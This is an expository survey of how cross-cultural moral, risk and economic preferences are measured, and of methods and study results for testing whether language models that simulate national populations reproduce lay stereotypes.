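For *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad and colleagues (2018) built a website where visitors decided what a driverless car with failed brakes should do. Either choice killed someone, and the possible victims differed in ways such as number, age, sex, fitness, social status and whether they were crossing legally. Visitors from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions. People nearly everywhere preferred to save more lives and to save the young, but the preference for the young was weaker in a cluster of countries that included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.

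Respondents to the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-2) rate how well each of 36 statements describes them, for instance that caring for people who have suffered is an important virtue. Atari and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* from the questionnaire that Graham and colleagues had used with American liberals and conservatives. The revision splits fairness into equality (everyone should get the same) and proportionality (people should get what they deserve), and keeps care, loyalty, authority and purity. In a study of 3,902 people from 19 populations, the foundation most closely related to the others varied from place to place. Two countries can therefore have similar average scores for purity even though purity is much more central to moral thinking in one than in the other.

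The World Values Survey is closer to an opinion poll. Since 1981, its researchers have surveyed representative national samples in repeated waves. Respondents rate, for example, how far divorce, abortion or cheating on taxes can be justified, from "never" to "always", and say whether most people can be trusted. In the wave that began in 2017, more than 60% of Norwegians and Swedes said most people can be trusted, compared with fewer than 10% of Colombians and Brazilians.

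Survey questions that seem to be about the same value can rank countries differently. Falk and colleagues compared the World Values Survey's measure of trust with the Global Preference Survey's across 60 countries and found a correlation of 0.49. For altruism, the correlation across 35 countries was 0.20, too weak to rule out chance. The World Values Survey measures altruism by whether respondents say it is important to do something for the good of society, while the Global Preference Survey uses their answers about giving to good causes and how much of an unexpected €1,000 they would donate. Someone who correctly guessed a country's answers on one altruism measure could easily be wrong about the other.

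### Reference groups, answer scales and samples

Self-ratings are hard to compare across countries because people who rate their own willingness to take risks probably judge it against what is normal around them. A moderately bold person in a country where most people are cautious may give herself the same score as a very bold person in a country where most people are bold. This *reference-group effect* tends to hide real differences between national averages.

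Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002) documented the reference-group effect, people's tendency to rate themselves against those around them, in *What's Wrong With Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (a Likert scale is a graded scale, such as one from "disagree" to "agree"). Experts agreed that East Asians are more collectivist than North Americans, but comparisons of self-ratings did not show this. When the researchers told participants which group to compare themselves with, the expected differences grew. The argument relies on the experts being right, which is somewhat doubtful given specialists' poor record of judging national personality.

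The effect can distort some measurements more than others. People do not need to compare themselves with their neighbours to choose between €160 and a lottery, or to decide whom a car should hit. But they may do so when they rate themselves, as they do for half of the Global Preference Survey's risk score and all of the MFQ-2. Such comparisons would mainly bring national averages closer together, so they cannot by themselves explain why the United States appears cautious on one measure and bold on another. That would require Americans to overrate their boldness, perhaps because they share the stereotype of the adventurous American. If so, the stereotype would have biased the measure researchers use to judge its accuracy. This is a conjecture that none of these studies tested.

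People in different cultures also use answer scales differently, some favouring the ends and others the middle whatever the question. Haering and Heinrich mention evidence that Chinese respondents tend to choose midpoints. On a moral questionnaire, a habit of choosing midpoints can look like moderate values, and a habit of agreeing can look like strong concern about everything. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing each person's answers with one another, for instance by checking whether that person rates loyalty above equality, but then they can't say whether one country cares more about morality overall.

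The people who answer may also differ from the rest of their country. Moral Machine participants were self-selected visitors to its website, mostly young, male and university-educated. The MFQ-2 samples came from online panels, which miss people without internet access and over-represent educated people in poorer countries. A Moral Machine average for Indonesia therefore describes only the Indonesians who found the site and took part. If they are unusually Westernised, the average may understate how far the country differs from the West.

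Even samples that aim to be representative have gaps. Gallup's survey in China left out Xinjiang and Tibet, which have less than 2% of the population, so the omission hardly affects the national average. Its survey in the United Arab Emirates left out non-Arabs, who make up more than half of the adult population, so the country's results describe only the preferences of its Arab residents.

### Can self-reports show that a stereotype is wrong?

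Terracciano and colleagues found that beliefs about national character do not match average personality scores, and concluded that the beliefs are inaccurate. This is one of the strongest findings about national stereotypes, but Heine, Buchtel and Norenzayan (2008), in *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?*, argued that the scores may be inaccurate instead, because of the reference-group effect.

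They took conscientiousness as their test case and measured it with indicators that did not depend on self-ratings, such as the accuracy of a country's public clocks and the speed at which its postal workers served customers. These indicators correlated strongly with beliefs about national character, but not with people's ratings of themselves or their acquaintances. On this evidence, the stereotypes were more accurate than the ratings that had supposedly refuted them.

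Ratings by acquaintances are open to the same objection, because an acquaintance in the same country is likely to apply the same local standard. Agreement between self-ratings and acquaintances' ratings shows that both reflect something real about individuals, but not that a score of 4 means the same in Japan as in Canada.

McCrae and colleagues maintain that average trait scores are a valid standard. The rival evidence relies on accurate clocks and fast post offices as signs of conscientiousness, but they are also signs of wealth. In 2007, McCrae and other colleagues argued that people infer a nation's character partly from its wealth and climate. If people assume that citizens of rich countries are conscientious, their beliefs will match the clock and post office measures even if those citizens are no more conscientious than people elsewhere.

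Two later studies by Mõttus and colleagues tested the objection more directly by having people from about 20 countries rate the same 30 fictional characters. If local standards differ, people in countries with higher standards should rate the same character as less conscientious. *Comparability of Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 21 Countries* (2012) found that the ratings were similar everywhere, and correcting for the small differences barely changed the order of the countries. That counts against the reference-group explanation, at least for this trait. But *The Effect of Response Style on Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 20 Countries* (2012) found clear differences in how readily people used the ends of the scale, and correcting for those changed the order. National averages on self-rating scales therefore remain open to doubt, though more because of how people use the scale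 than because of whom they compare themselves with.

The dispute matters less when people predict answers instead of character. If someone guesses that the average Japanese respondent will choose 8 on a ten-point scale and the average turns out to be 5, the guess was wrong about the answers, regardless of what Japanese people are actually like. Researchers can therefore measure mispredictions without first deciding whether Heine or McCrae is right. But a wrong guess does not show that the guesser has the wrong idea of Japanese values, since he may not know that Japanese respondents avoid the ends of the scale.

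## How to test whether a model shares the human error

To test for a shared error, a researcher needs three numbers for each question and country: the measured preference *M*, the average lay prediction *P* and the model's simulated answer *S*. The closest precedents studied groups within a country. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, compared models' answers with what members of 16 American groups wrote as themselves and with what outsiders wrote when imitating them. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, showed people ambiguous images. Some people gave their own interpretations, and others predicted how groups such as Republicans or women would interpret the images. Two models then did both tasks, a design that would also work for nations.

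### Collecting the three numbers

A researcher repeating the 1999 lottery study with a model added needs new answers from students in Chicago and Shanghai, because the old ones may no longer describe either city. In 1999 every student made their own choices and predicted other people's. It is safer to have different students do each task, since an unusually bold group might choose boldly and also expect boldness from others, which would correlate the errors in *M* and *P*.

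All three numbers must describe the same people. Hsee and Weber told students to assume that the Chinese person was like most college students in China, and that a yuan was worth as much to that person as a dollar was to an American. If the prompt mentions only "a Chinese person", the simulation covers a different population from the one in the students' choices and guesses.

The researcher then runs the simulation with both first-person and third-person prompts. Each simulated student answers all seven questions in a set, so she can calculate the same index from 1 to 8. She also needs the same rule for excluding students who give contradictory answers, which in 1999 removed between one and eight Americans and between 11 and 20 Chinese students from each set of questions.

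Only questions on which *P* and *M* disagree can separate stereotype from knowledge, because on other questions a model would give the same answer using either one. Chuyao Wang's study of 30 countries could not separate the two, and Wang concludes that doing so requires varying one without the other. Questions that people get wrong provide that variation.

Choosing those questions can itself create a bias. Some will show a large disagreement only because sampling error moved *M* away from *P*. The true value is then closer to *P* than *M* is, so a perfectly accurate model will seem to lean towards the stereotype. The researcher can avoid this by using half of the respondents' answers to choose the questions and the other half to calculate *M*.

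### A position score

A simple way to compare the three numbers is to ask where the simulated gap between two countries lies on the line from the measured gap to the predicted one:

position score = (simulated gap − measured gap) / (predicted gap − measured gap)

A score of 0 means the simulation matches people's choices, and a score of 1 means it matches their guesses. This score and the regression described later are illustrations, not published standards.

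In the 1999 data, the Chinese average minus the American average was 4.23 − 3.41 = 0.82 for choices and 3.97 − 4.60 = −0.63 for predictions. Suppose a hypothetical model puts the Chinese average 0.30 points below the American average. Its score is (−0.30 − 0.82) / (−0.63 − 0.82) = 0.77, about three quarters of the way from the choices to the predictions.

A model that gives both cities the same index has a gap of zero and scores 0.57. A model that ranks the countries correctly still scores 0.41 if it shrinks the real gap to 28% of its size, the typical figure in Wang's main test. A model can therefore appear to partly share the stereotype when it only understates the difference between the countries, so the researcher must also check the sign of the gap. Here, the model ranks the countries as people did only if its gap is negative by more than chance would explain.

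The score of a model that shows no difference depends on the questions, as the four sets from 1999 show. The predicted gaps below are averages of the guesses from both groups of students.

| Questions | Measured gap | Predicted gap | Score of a model that shows no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains | 1.06 | −0.75 | 0.59 |
| Small gains | 1.17 | −0.54 | 0.68 |
| Large losses | 0.84 | −0.60 | 0.58 |
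| Small losses | 0.21 | −0.69 | 0.23 |

Compression matters least for small losses, because the real gap is small. The ideal question would have no real gap, only one that people wrongly expect. To see why, suppose the real gap between two countries is 20 percentage points on some questions, where people reverse or exaggerate it, and zero on others, where people imagine one.

| Simulation | Real gap 20, people guess −20 | Real gap 20, people guess 40 | Real gap 0, people guess 20 |
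|---|---|---|---|
| Goes halfway from the real gap to people's guess | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shrinks every real gap to a fifth | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Enlarges every real gap by half | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

A good test includes all three kinds of question, because only the model that leans towards people's guesses scores above zero in every column. A model could plausibly exaggerate the gaps between countries. *When Synthetic Users Fail* reports that for two Claude models and the larger of its Llama models, country predicted answers to the World Values Survey more strongly than it does among real people, on nearly all of 32 combinations of question and country. This can also happen when simulated people within a country answer too much alike, so it does not prove that the gaps between national averages were too large.

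The score has other weaknesses. It becomes unstable when the predicted and measured gaps are close, because the denominator is then nearly zero. It also depends on whose predictions are used. The invented gap of −0.30 scores 0.83 against the American students' predictions and 0.71 against the Shanghai students'. Finally, the score ignores levels, so a model could get the gap exactly right while making both nations far too bold. The researcher should therefore also compare *S* with *M* and *P* for each country separately.

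### Why correlating the errors misleads

Across many countries and questions, a positive correlation between the model's errors, *S* − *M*, and people's errors, *P* − *M*, does not by itself show that the model shares the human error, because both errors contain *M*. If a country's measured value is unusually high, both errors will tend to be low, even if the model and the people have nothing in common.

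Suppose that *S*, *P* and *M* are unrelated and have the same variance *v*. Each error then has variance 2*v*, and the two errors have covariance *v* because both include *M*. Their correlation is *v* / 2*v* = 0.5, so even a model that picked its answers at random would appear to share people's errors.

Karl Pearson described this problem in 1897. As *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* recounts, he showed that two ratios with the same denominator correlate at about 0.5 even when all three quantities are unrelated and equally variable. The problem also arises in medical trials that compare two treatments with one control group. *Pearls and perils of an implantable defibrillator trial using a common control* gives the correlation between the two comparisons as 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the size of the control group relative to each treatment group, so the correlation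 is 0.5 when all the groups are the same size.

In a trial, a larger control group reduces the correlation, because the comparisons share only the chance variation in that group. A larger survey helps less here, because *M* also varies with real differences between countries, which remain at any sample size.

This spurious correlation grows when answers vary less across countries than the measurements do. If unrelated simulated answers vary only 28% as much as the measured ones, while people's guesses vary as much as the measurements, the expected correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.68. If the model and people each give a single answer for all countries, it reaches 1, since each error is then a constant minus *M*.

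### Using measurements and predictions together

A better approach is to leave *S* as it is and estimate how it depends on *M* and *P* together:

*S* = *a* + *bM* + *cP* + error

The weight *b* is how much the simulated answer rises with the measured preference when the lay prediction is held fixed, and *c* is how much it rises with the lay prediction when the measured preference is held fixed. An accurate model would have *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, and one that copied people's guesses would have *b* = 0 and *c* = 1. If a model gave its default answer for every country, both weights would be zero. If it compressed real differences to 28% of their size, *b* would be 0.28 and *c* would still be zero. The regression can therefore distinguish compression from a shared error, which a single position score cannot.

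The regression needs far more data than the 1999 study, which covers two countries and four sets of questions. It also needs a separate constant *a* for each question. Otherwise it will mostly detect that some questions get higher answers than others everywhere. In Wang's main test, the correlation between simulated and real country averages was 0.82 with all questions pooled, but the median correlation for individual questions was 0.44.

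Noise in *M* is a subtler problem. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate it with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, both of which rise on hot days. In their simulated data, controlling for recorded temperature removed the link between the two. When they controlled for people's rough ratings of the heat instead, a correlation of 0.33 remained, because the ratings captured only part of the temperature and ice cream sales still reflected the rest. In 10,000 repetitions, this false link was statistically significant 92% of the time.

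In the test of a language model, the true preference corresponds to the temperature, *M* to the rough rating, and *P* to the ice cream. If people's guesses are partly right, *P* carries some information about the true preference that a noisy *M* misses, so the regression attributes part of the true preference's effect to *P*.

The size of the bias is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose a model reproduces true preferences perfectly and ignores popular belief, so that *c* should be zero. Let *r* be the correlation between people's guesses and true preferences, and let *α* be the reliability of *M*, the share of its variation that is real. If true preferences and guesses vary equally, the regression gives on average

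*c* = *r*(1 − *α*) / (1 − *αr*²)

With *r* = 0.5 and a reliability of 0.8, *c* is 0.125. If the reliability is only 0.5, *c* rises to 0.29, and the researcher might conclude that a flawless model relies on stereotypes. Adding more countries and questions doesn't help. Westfall and Yarkoni show that false findings become more common as a sample grows, because the bias remains while the margin of error shrinks.

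The bias can also go the other way. If people's guesses run opposite to the truth, as they did for risk in 1999, *r* is negative and noise in *M* pushes *c* below its true value, which would hide a shared error. *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions* makes the same general point about medical data, that errors in a control variable can bias the other estimates in either direction.

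How noisy *M* is depends on what it is meant to measure. When Wang split the European Social Survey's respondents into random halves, the country averages correlated at 0.98, so sampling error hardly matters for predicting answers to that survey. *M* is noisier as a measure of a preference such as trust or altruism, because two good surveys can rank countries quite differently on the same preference. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate measurement error and allow for it. These models work best with more than one measure of each preference.

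### When the model may have read the study

Hsee and Weber's article is freely available online, and its abstract gives both the students' choices and their opposite predictions. A model trained on it could make the simulated Shanghai students bolder just by reproducing the published result, which would move *S* towards *M* and hide a shared error that the model shows on other questions. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) likewise argues that *contamination*, the presence of test material in a model's training data, should make models look more like people than they are. So if a model may have been trained on the 1999 study, simulating Americans as bold is stronger evidence that it shares the error than simulating Chinese students as bold is evidence that it doesn't.

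Researchers seldom compare models with people on new scenarios. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite a review in which only one of 53 studies did so. They advise anyone who wants to generalise from a simulation to use a model with public training data, or material that appeared after the model's training ended.

They also describe a way to proceed when some contamination is unavoidable. The researcher defines a complete set of possible questions, such as every lottery within a certain range of prizes, odds and sure amounts, and draws a random sample from it. She uses part of the sample to choose the prompt and the rest to measure accuracy. This accuracy estimate is valid for the whole set even if the model has memorised some of the questions, but it is not valid for other kinds of choice.

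She could adapt checks from two further studies. *CogGym* (2026) asked models without internet access to name the paper an experiment came from. Some could, but recognising the source did not seem to affect how well they matched the human data. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) gave a model a paper's reference and main claim, asked for the size of the effect, and flagged any answer very close to the published one. It would also help to ask the model directly which nation's students gambled more in the 1999 study. If it answers correctly but still simulates Americans as bolder, it has the fact but fails to use it in the simulation.

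Rewording the questions guards only against word-for-word recall. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that a model can still use knowledge spread across many texts when a question is paraphrased, so only new material can test for it. Changing the sums in a lottery question adds little new, because a model that remembers which nation was bolder can apply that to any sum. Zhao and colleagues used abstract art and Rorschach inkblots because neither has an established meaning, although much has been written about the inkblots.

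New questions require new measurements and predictions from people in every country, which removes much of the saving that makes simulation attractive. But a second human sample provides a realistic standard for the simulation, since even real people don't exactly reproduce an earlier sample's averages. *CogGym* repeated 15 experiments with 521 people, and the new averages accounted for 84% of the variation in the original ones, compared with 62% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

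### Scales, prompts and simple predictions

Some apparent stereotypes come from how a researcher asks the question. The answer scale should have words at both ends, because Wang's models ranked countries backwards on some questions when the scale had only numbers. On a single question, that mistake looks just like a reversed stereotype.

The language of the prompt matters too. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared simulated and real choices in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing, and found that two OpenAI models deviated further from the real choices when prompted in Chinese than in English. A researcher who simulates people in Chicago in English and people in Shanghai in Chinese can't tell an effect of nationality from an effect of language, so she needs to test both cities in both languages. Currency can cause the same problem, since a prize in yuan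 suggests China even when the prompt names no country.

A researcher should also try several wordings of the first-person and third-person prompts. One version should give each simulated student the wrong country and change nothing else. If the answers stay the same, the country label is not producing the gap. Repeating an identical run shows how much the results vary by chance. In Wang's study, the correlation for a typical question changed by 0.06 between two such runs, so a smaller difference between prompts could easily be due to chance.

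Finally, the simulation needs a baseline that uses no language model. In Wang's data, a prediction from each country's region and GDP per person reached a median correlation of 0.62 with the real averages, compared with 0.44 for the full simulation. People and models may also both judge a nation's character partly by its wealth, so they could be wrong about the same countries even if the model had never absorbed the stereotype. If *P* keeps its weight after the researcher adds GDP to the regression, wealth alone does not explain why the model and the people agree.

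## Simulated risk and economic preferences

No one appears to have put Hsee and Weber's lottery questions to a language model. Researchers have simulated other surveys of economic preferences and, in two studies, compared the simulated answers with those of the real respondents. They did not ask laypeople to predict the answers in either study, so the results show how far the models depart from measured preferences but give only indirect evidence on whether people make the same mistakes.

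### A virtual Global Preference Survey

The larger of the two, *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* (2026), reran the Global Preference Survey with simulated people. For each of about 70,000 original respondents, the researchers told a model that it was a person of the same age, gender, region, country and self-rated cognitive skill. The model then answered the survey's questions on risk, patience, trust, altruism, returning favours and punishing unfairness. The prompts used 42 local languages and local sums of money. The researchers sent each question separately, without the model's earlier answers.

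The simulation covered 74 of the 76 countries. In each country, it included only people who had answered in that country's most common survey language. This kept nearly all the American and Chinese respondents but only 29% of the Rwandans.

The researchers judged each simulation by how many published findings from the real survey it reproduced. Of these findings, 18 concern individuals (for example, men take more risks than women) and 35 concern countries (for example, richer countries are more patient).

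| Model | When tested | Individual findings reproduced (of 18) | Country findings reproduced (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | August 2024 | 14 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | March 2025 | 11 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | March 2025 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | April–May 2025 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | April–May 2025 | 14 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, English prompts | April–May 2025 | 12 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | September 2025 | 12 | 13 |
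| Gemini 2.5 Flash | September–October 2025 | 10 | 5 |

A finding for a country counted as reproduced if the simulated correlation had the right sign and reached the lenient 10% level of statistical significance. Random answers would pass that test about one time in 20, or once or twice in 35 attempts, so the first GPT-4o-mini run did no better than chance. A programming error may have contributed to this result, because the script discarded any self-rating of 0 and asked again until the model gave a different number.

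### Matching individual people

Within countries, the correlation between simulated and real answers was positive in 99% of cases for risk and 97% for patience, averaged over the eight simulations. For trust it was positive in only 51%, about what chance would give.

Most of these correlations were weak. When the researchers regressed people's real risk scores on their simulated ones, the average coefficient was 0.21, where 1 would mean that real scores rose as fast as simulated scores. It was 0.07 for patience and 0.03 for trust. Controlling for age, gender and self-rated skill cut the risk coefficient to 0.03, while controlling for country left it almost unchanged. The models' modest success with individuals thus came from demographic patterns, such as men's greater willingness to take risks, and differences between countries contributed little.

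The trust results show how a wrong association can distort a simulation. Real respondents who rated their mathematical skill highly were slightly more trusting than others. GPT-4o, both Gemini models, and GPT-4o-mini with English prompts clearly reversed this pattern. In most countries, these four simulations also had negative correlations for trust. The models apparently associate intelligence with suspicion. Many people may do the same, but the study has no lay predictions to test this.

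The simulated respondents also varied too little. On the trust question, which allows 11 answers, a country's simulated respondents gave on average a quarter as many different answers as its real respondents.

### Matching countries

Averaging made the match worse here, although it often improves a simulation because individual errors cancel out. Chance variation can't explain this, since two random halves of a country's simulated respondents gave almost identical averages. The models' errors about countries were systematic, as some of the correlations show.

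| Correlation across countries | Real survey | Range over the eight simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Patience and GDP per person | 0.63 | −0.29 to 0.29 |
| Patience and individualism | 0.67 | −0.28 to 0.27 |
| Risk-taking and strength of family ties | 0.34 | 0.07 to 0.56 |
| Risk-taking and cultural avoidance of uncertainty | −0.32 | −0.23 to 0.22 |
| Trust and distance from the equator | 0.28 | −0.52 to 0.12 |

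The simulations did especially poorly on patience. Across countries, measured patience has a correlation of 0.63 with GDP, but none of the simulations came close to reproducing that link. GPT-4o reproduced the most country findings overall, but it reversed the geographic pattern of trust.

The simulations did somewhat better on risk-taking. In the real survey, people take more risks in countries with stronger family ties, and all eight simulations showed a relationship in the same direction. The cushion hypothesis predicts this relationship, while the stereotype that close-knit societies are cautious predicts the opposite. However, this result doesn't establish that the models avoid the stereotype, because many African countries combine strong family ties with high measured risk-taking. A model that only associated Africa or poverty with risk could produce the same correlation.

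The simulations did worse on a comparison closer to the contrast between America and China. None of the eight reproduced the survey's pattern of risk-taking in more and less individualistic countries. A simulation could fail by reversing a difference, missing one or inventing one, so these failures don't show whether the models overstated risk-taking in individualistic countries.

Correlations across 74 countries also don't show whether a model ranks Americans above Chinese people on risk-taking. That ranking would be hard to interpret anyway, because the stereotype puts Americans first and the real survey's regional averages suggest the same order. Pairs of countries that laypeople put in the wrong order may be more informative. Researchers could find such pairs by asking laypeople to predict the survey's results and comparing their answers with its public data.

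The average correlation between pairs of simulations was 0.82 for the models' estimates of how age, gender and cognitive skill affect preferences, but 0.30 for their estimates of how culture does. If every model had absorbed the same popular picture of the world's nations, we would expect closer agreement about culture. This is weak evidence against one common stereotype, though each model could still have absorbed parts of it.

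### Gender gaps

The study's gender results came closest to popular beliefs. All eight simulations exaggerated how much more altruistic women are than men, and seven exaggerated how much more trusting they are. *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* links this to research by Exley and colleagues on people's beliefs about women's generosity. Models and people may well share this error, but confirming that would require people's predictions of these same survey answers.

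Compared with the survey, the models overstated women's caution most in countries with strong gender stereotypes. This is weaker evidence that the models learned local prejudices than it may seem, because the overstatement is the simulated gender gap minus the real one, and real gaps are larger in countries with more gender equality. A model that applied the same gap everywhere would therefore overstate it most in less equal countries. When the researchers examined the simulated gaps alone, only GPT-4o-mini with English prompts showed a clear link with local stereotypes.

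### Lottery choices in four cities

In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models released in 2024, GPT-4o and o1-mini, choose between lotteries as if they were respondents to existing surveys. The surveys covered 64 people in Sydney, 997 in Hong Kong, 145 in Nanjing and 101 taxi drivers in Dhaka. The researchers gave the models each respondent's city, age, gender, education and income, ran every choice three times and kept the majority answer.

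They summarised the choices with a standard formula for *constant relative risk aversion*, which gives the utility, or subjective value, of receiving an amount *x*:

*U*(*x*) = *x*^(1 − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

The number *r* measures risk aversion. If *r* is 0, utility equals the amount of money, and the person chooses the option with the higher average payout. As *r* rises, extra money adds less utility, so a large prize compensates less for the risk of ending up with little. (At *r* = 1, economists use the logarithm of *x* instead.) A negative *r* describes someone who seeks risk. The word "relative" means that multiplying every sum by the same number doesn't change the choice.

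The first question in Sydney was a choice between a sure 8 and a gamble with equal chances of paying 20 or 0.5. The gamble pays 10.25 on average. To someone with the Sydney respondents' average *r* of 0.42, it is worth a sure 7.3, so they would narrowly prefer the 8. To someone with the average *r* of GPT-4o's simulated Sydney residents, 1.387, it is worth only 1.7.

| Average risk aversion (*r*) | Real respondents | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
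|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
| Dhaka | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Nanjing | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

Both models were more cautious than the real respondents everywhere, except that o1-mini was bolder in Hong Kong. This caution is more surprising because the prompt told the models to focus on the difference in expected value between the options, which, if anything, should have moved *r* towards zero.

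GPT-4o correctly ranked the four cities by willingness to take risks, with Nanjing highest. That seems to count against a stereotype of Chinese caution, but some of the differences between cities could come from the questions. People in Sydney and Hong Kong chose between a gamble and a sure amount, while people in Dhaka and Nanjing chose between two gambles.

Sydney and Hong Kong can be compared more directly because their lotteries were identical except that the Hong Kong sums were 100 times larger, which makes no difference under the formula. The Hong Kong respondents were more cautious, perhaps partly because they were older and included more women. The simulated Hong Kong respondents were also more cautious with GPT-4o, but less cautious than the Sydney ones with o1-mini. Someone who relied on the stereotype of Chinese caution would have guessed the real order correctly, so GPT-4o's result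 could reflect either knowledge or the stereotype, while o1-mini's result fits neither.

The larger errors that Song and colleagues found with Chinese prompts came mostly from GPT-4o's estimate for Nanjing, which rose from 0.357 to 0.951, far above the real 0.130. Its Hong Kong estimate barely changed, from 1.620 to 1.654. o1-mini's estimate rose slightly for Nanjing, from 0.229 to 0.250, and fell for Hong Kong, from 0.509 to 0.390. Chinese prompts therefore did not make the simulated people consistently more cautious. The researchers suspect that the models learned mainly from English text and missed cultural cues in Chinese, but did not test this.

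### Models' default attitude to risk

The excess caution could be projection, if the models tend to be cautious whoever they simulate. Buchanan and Foster (2026) found in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that all twelve models they tested were risk-averse in an investment task, though to different degrees. But the models' preferences also shifted between versions of the task in ways a consistent investor's would not.

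In *Artificial Finance*, Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok (2025) gave language models 14 questions from the International Test on Risk Attitudes, the 53-country survey behind the study by Rieger, Wang and Hens. They tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and several OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o1, all from 2024 or early 2025, without assigning them a nationality. The models mostly valued lotteries at their average payout, as a risk-neutral person would. For one lottery, the models' median answer was 6,000, while the median across all countries and models combined was 100.

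GPT-4o looked close to risk-neutral in this study and very cautious in the four-city study. The tasks differed in several ways. In one, the model gave open-ended answers for itself, and in the other it chose between two options on behalf of a described person. A researcher checking for projection must therefore measure a model's default on the same questions rather than take it from another study.

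The models' overall pattern of answers was closest to that of respondents in Tanzania, although earlier research on values had found models closest to Western populations. Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok suggest that East African workers, whom AI companies hire to rate models' answers, may have influenced the models. They have no direct evidence for this. Another possible explanation for the resemblance to one country out of 53 is that the Tanzanian participants gave unusually high values for the lotteries.

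### National wealth

In the virtual Global Preference Survey, the models matched people better in richer countries, but the effect on correlations was small. In a country ten times as rich as another, the correlation between real and simulated answers was about 0.02 higher. Neither population nor the number of internet users had a consistent effect, which counts against the simple idea that models do better wherever more people write online. Surveys may also be less accurate in poorer countries, which would make any simulation look worse there.

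*Simulating human well-being with large language models* found a similar pattern using profiles of 64,000 people in 64 countries. Four language models predicted well-being less accurately than ordinary regressions did, and their largest errors were in countries underrepresented in digital data. *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, by González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja, is more optimistic. It puts simulated members of such populations through classic economic experiments, but the models' training data may include descriptions of those experiments' results.

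National wealth also strongly affects how newer models treat a country label. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked five models to act as an assistant and decide whether a user should accept money to wait an hour for an appointment. The prompts differed only in the user's country, one of 193, and in the payment, from $1 to $25. The tests began in May 2026 and covered Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Mistral Large 3. All five models required the highest payments on average for users in Europe, and four required the lowest for users in Africa.

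For DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a country's average income accounted for more than 80% of the variation in these amounts, and measured patience for less than 30%. The other models' answers followed income less closely and changed with the wording of the prompt. With one version, Mistral Large 3 set the price at the maximum of $25 for all 193 countries.

Putting a higher price on an hour in a country with higher wages isn't necessarily a mistake, and He and colleagues do not treat income as the correct standard. They had no human answers to the same offers, so they cannot tell whether the models over- or underestimated what users would accept. Their study does show that models can treat a country label largely as a signal of wealth, and laypeople may do the same.

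Wealth has a large effect on simulated individuals too. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, gamble as rich and poor characters. Its largest reported difference in risk scores was more than four standard deviations, compared with a gap of about 0.18 between men and women in the real Global Preference Survey. The paper suggests that the model may have learned how wealth affects real decisions, or may be reproducing cultural images of rich and poor people. It adds that the distinction may be only a matter of framing if both explanations predict the same behaviour, but they do so only where popular belief is accurate. For the students in Chicago and Shanghai, they predict opposite results.

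## Simulated moral values and social norms

In studies of moral values, researchers usually ask a model to predict a country's average answer instead of simulating its residents one by one. Two large studies from 2026 used this method. One concluded that models stereotype non-Western countries, while the other concluded that models make all societies look too similar. Both compared the models' estimates with measured preferences, not with laypeople's predictions.

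### Moral concern in 48 countries

*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail and colleagues, *PNAS*, March 2026) took its measured preferences from 90,802 people who had answered a questionnaire on care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports that the researchers weighted these answers to match each country's population by age and sex. They then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would rate each of the questionnaire's statements from 1 to 5. They asked each question ten times and collected 103,680 estimates. They also ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro.

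To summarise how far a model was from a country's real answers, they calculated the Euclidean distance across the six values:

*d* = √[(*S*₁ − *M*₁)² + … + (*S*₆ − *M*₆)²]

Here *S*₁ is the model's estimate for the first value, *M*₁ is the measured average for that value, and so on. A model that is half a point too low on all six values has a distance of √(6 × 0.25), or about 1.22, and so does a model that is half a point too high on three values and half a point too low on the other three. The distance therefore gives the size of the error but not its direction, which is visible only in the differences for individual values.

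The distance was largest for countries in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The direction of the errors depended on the value and the region. The models tended to overestimate care and authority in Western countries, and underestimated equality and purity in most countries, particularly less Westernised ones. Overall, they overestimated moral concern in countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia.

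The models were more reliable for some countries than for others. According to UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o estimated overall moral concern more accurately for Western nations. Mohammad Atari, one of the researchers, told IT Brief Australia in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (2026) that models get the values of the United States, Belgium or Germany mostly right, but those of Egypt and Turkey quite wrong.

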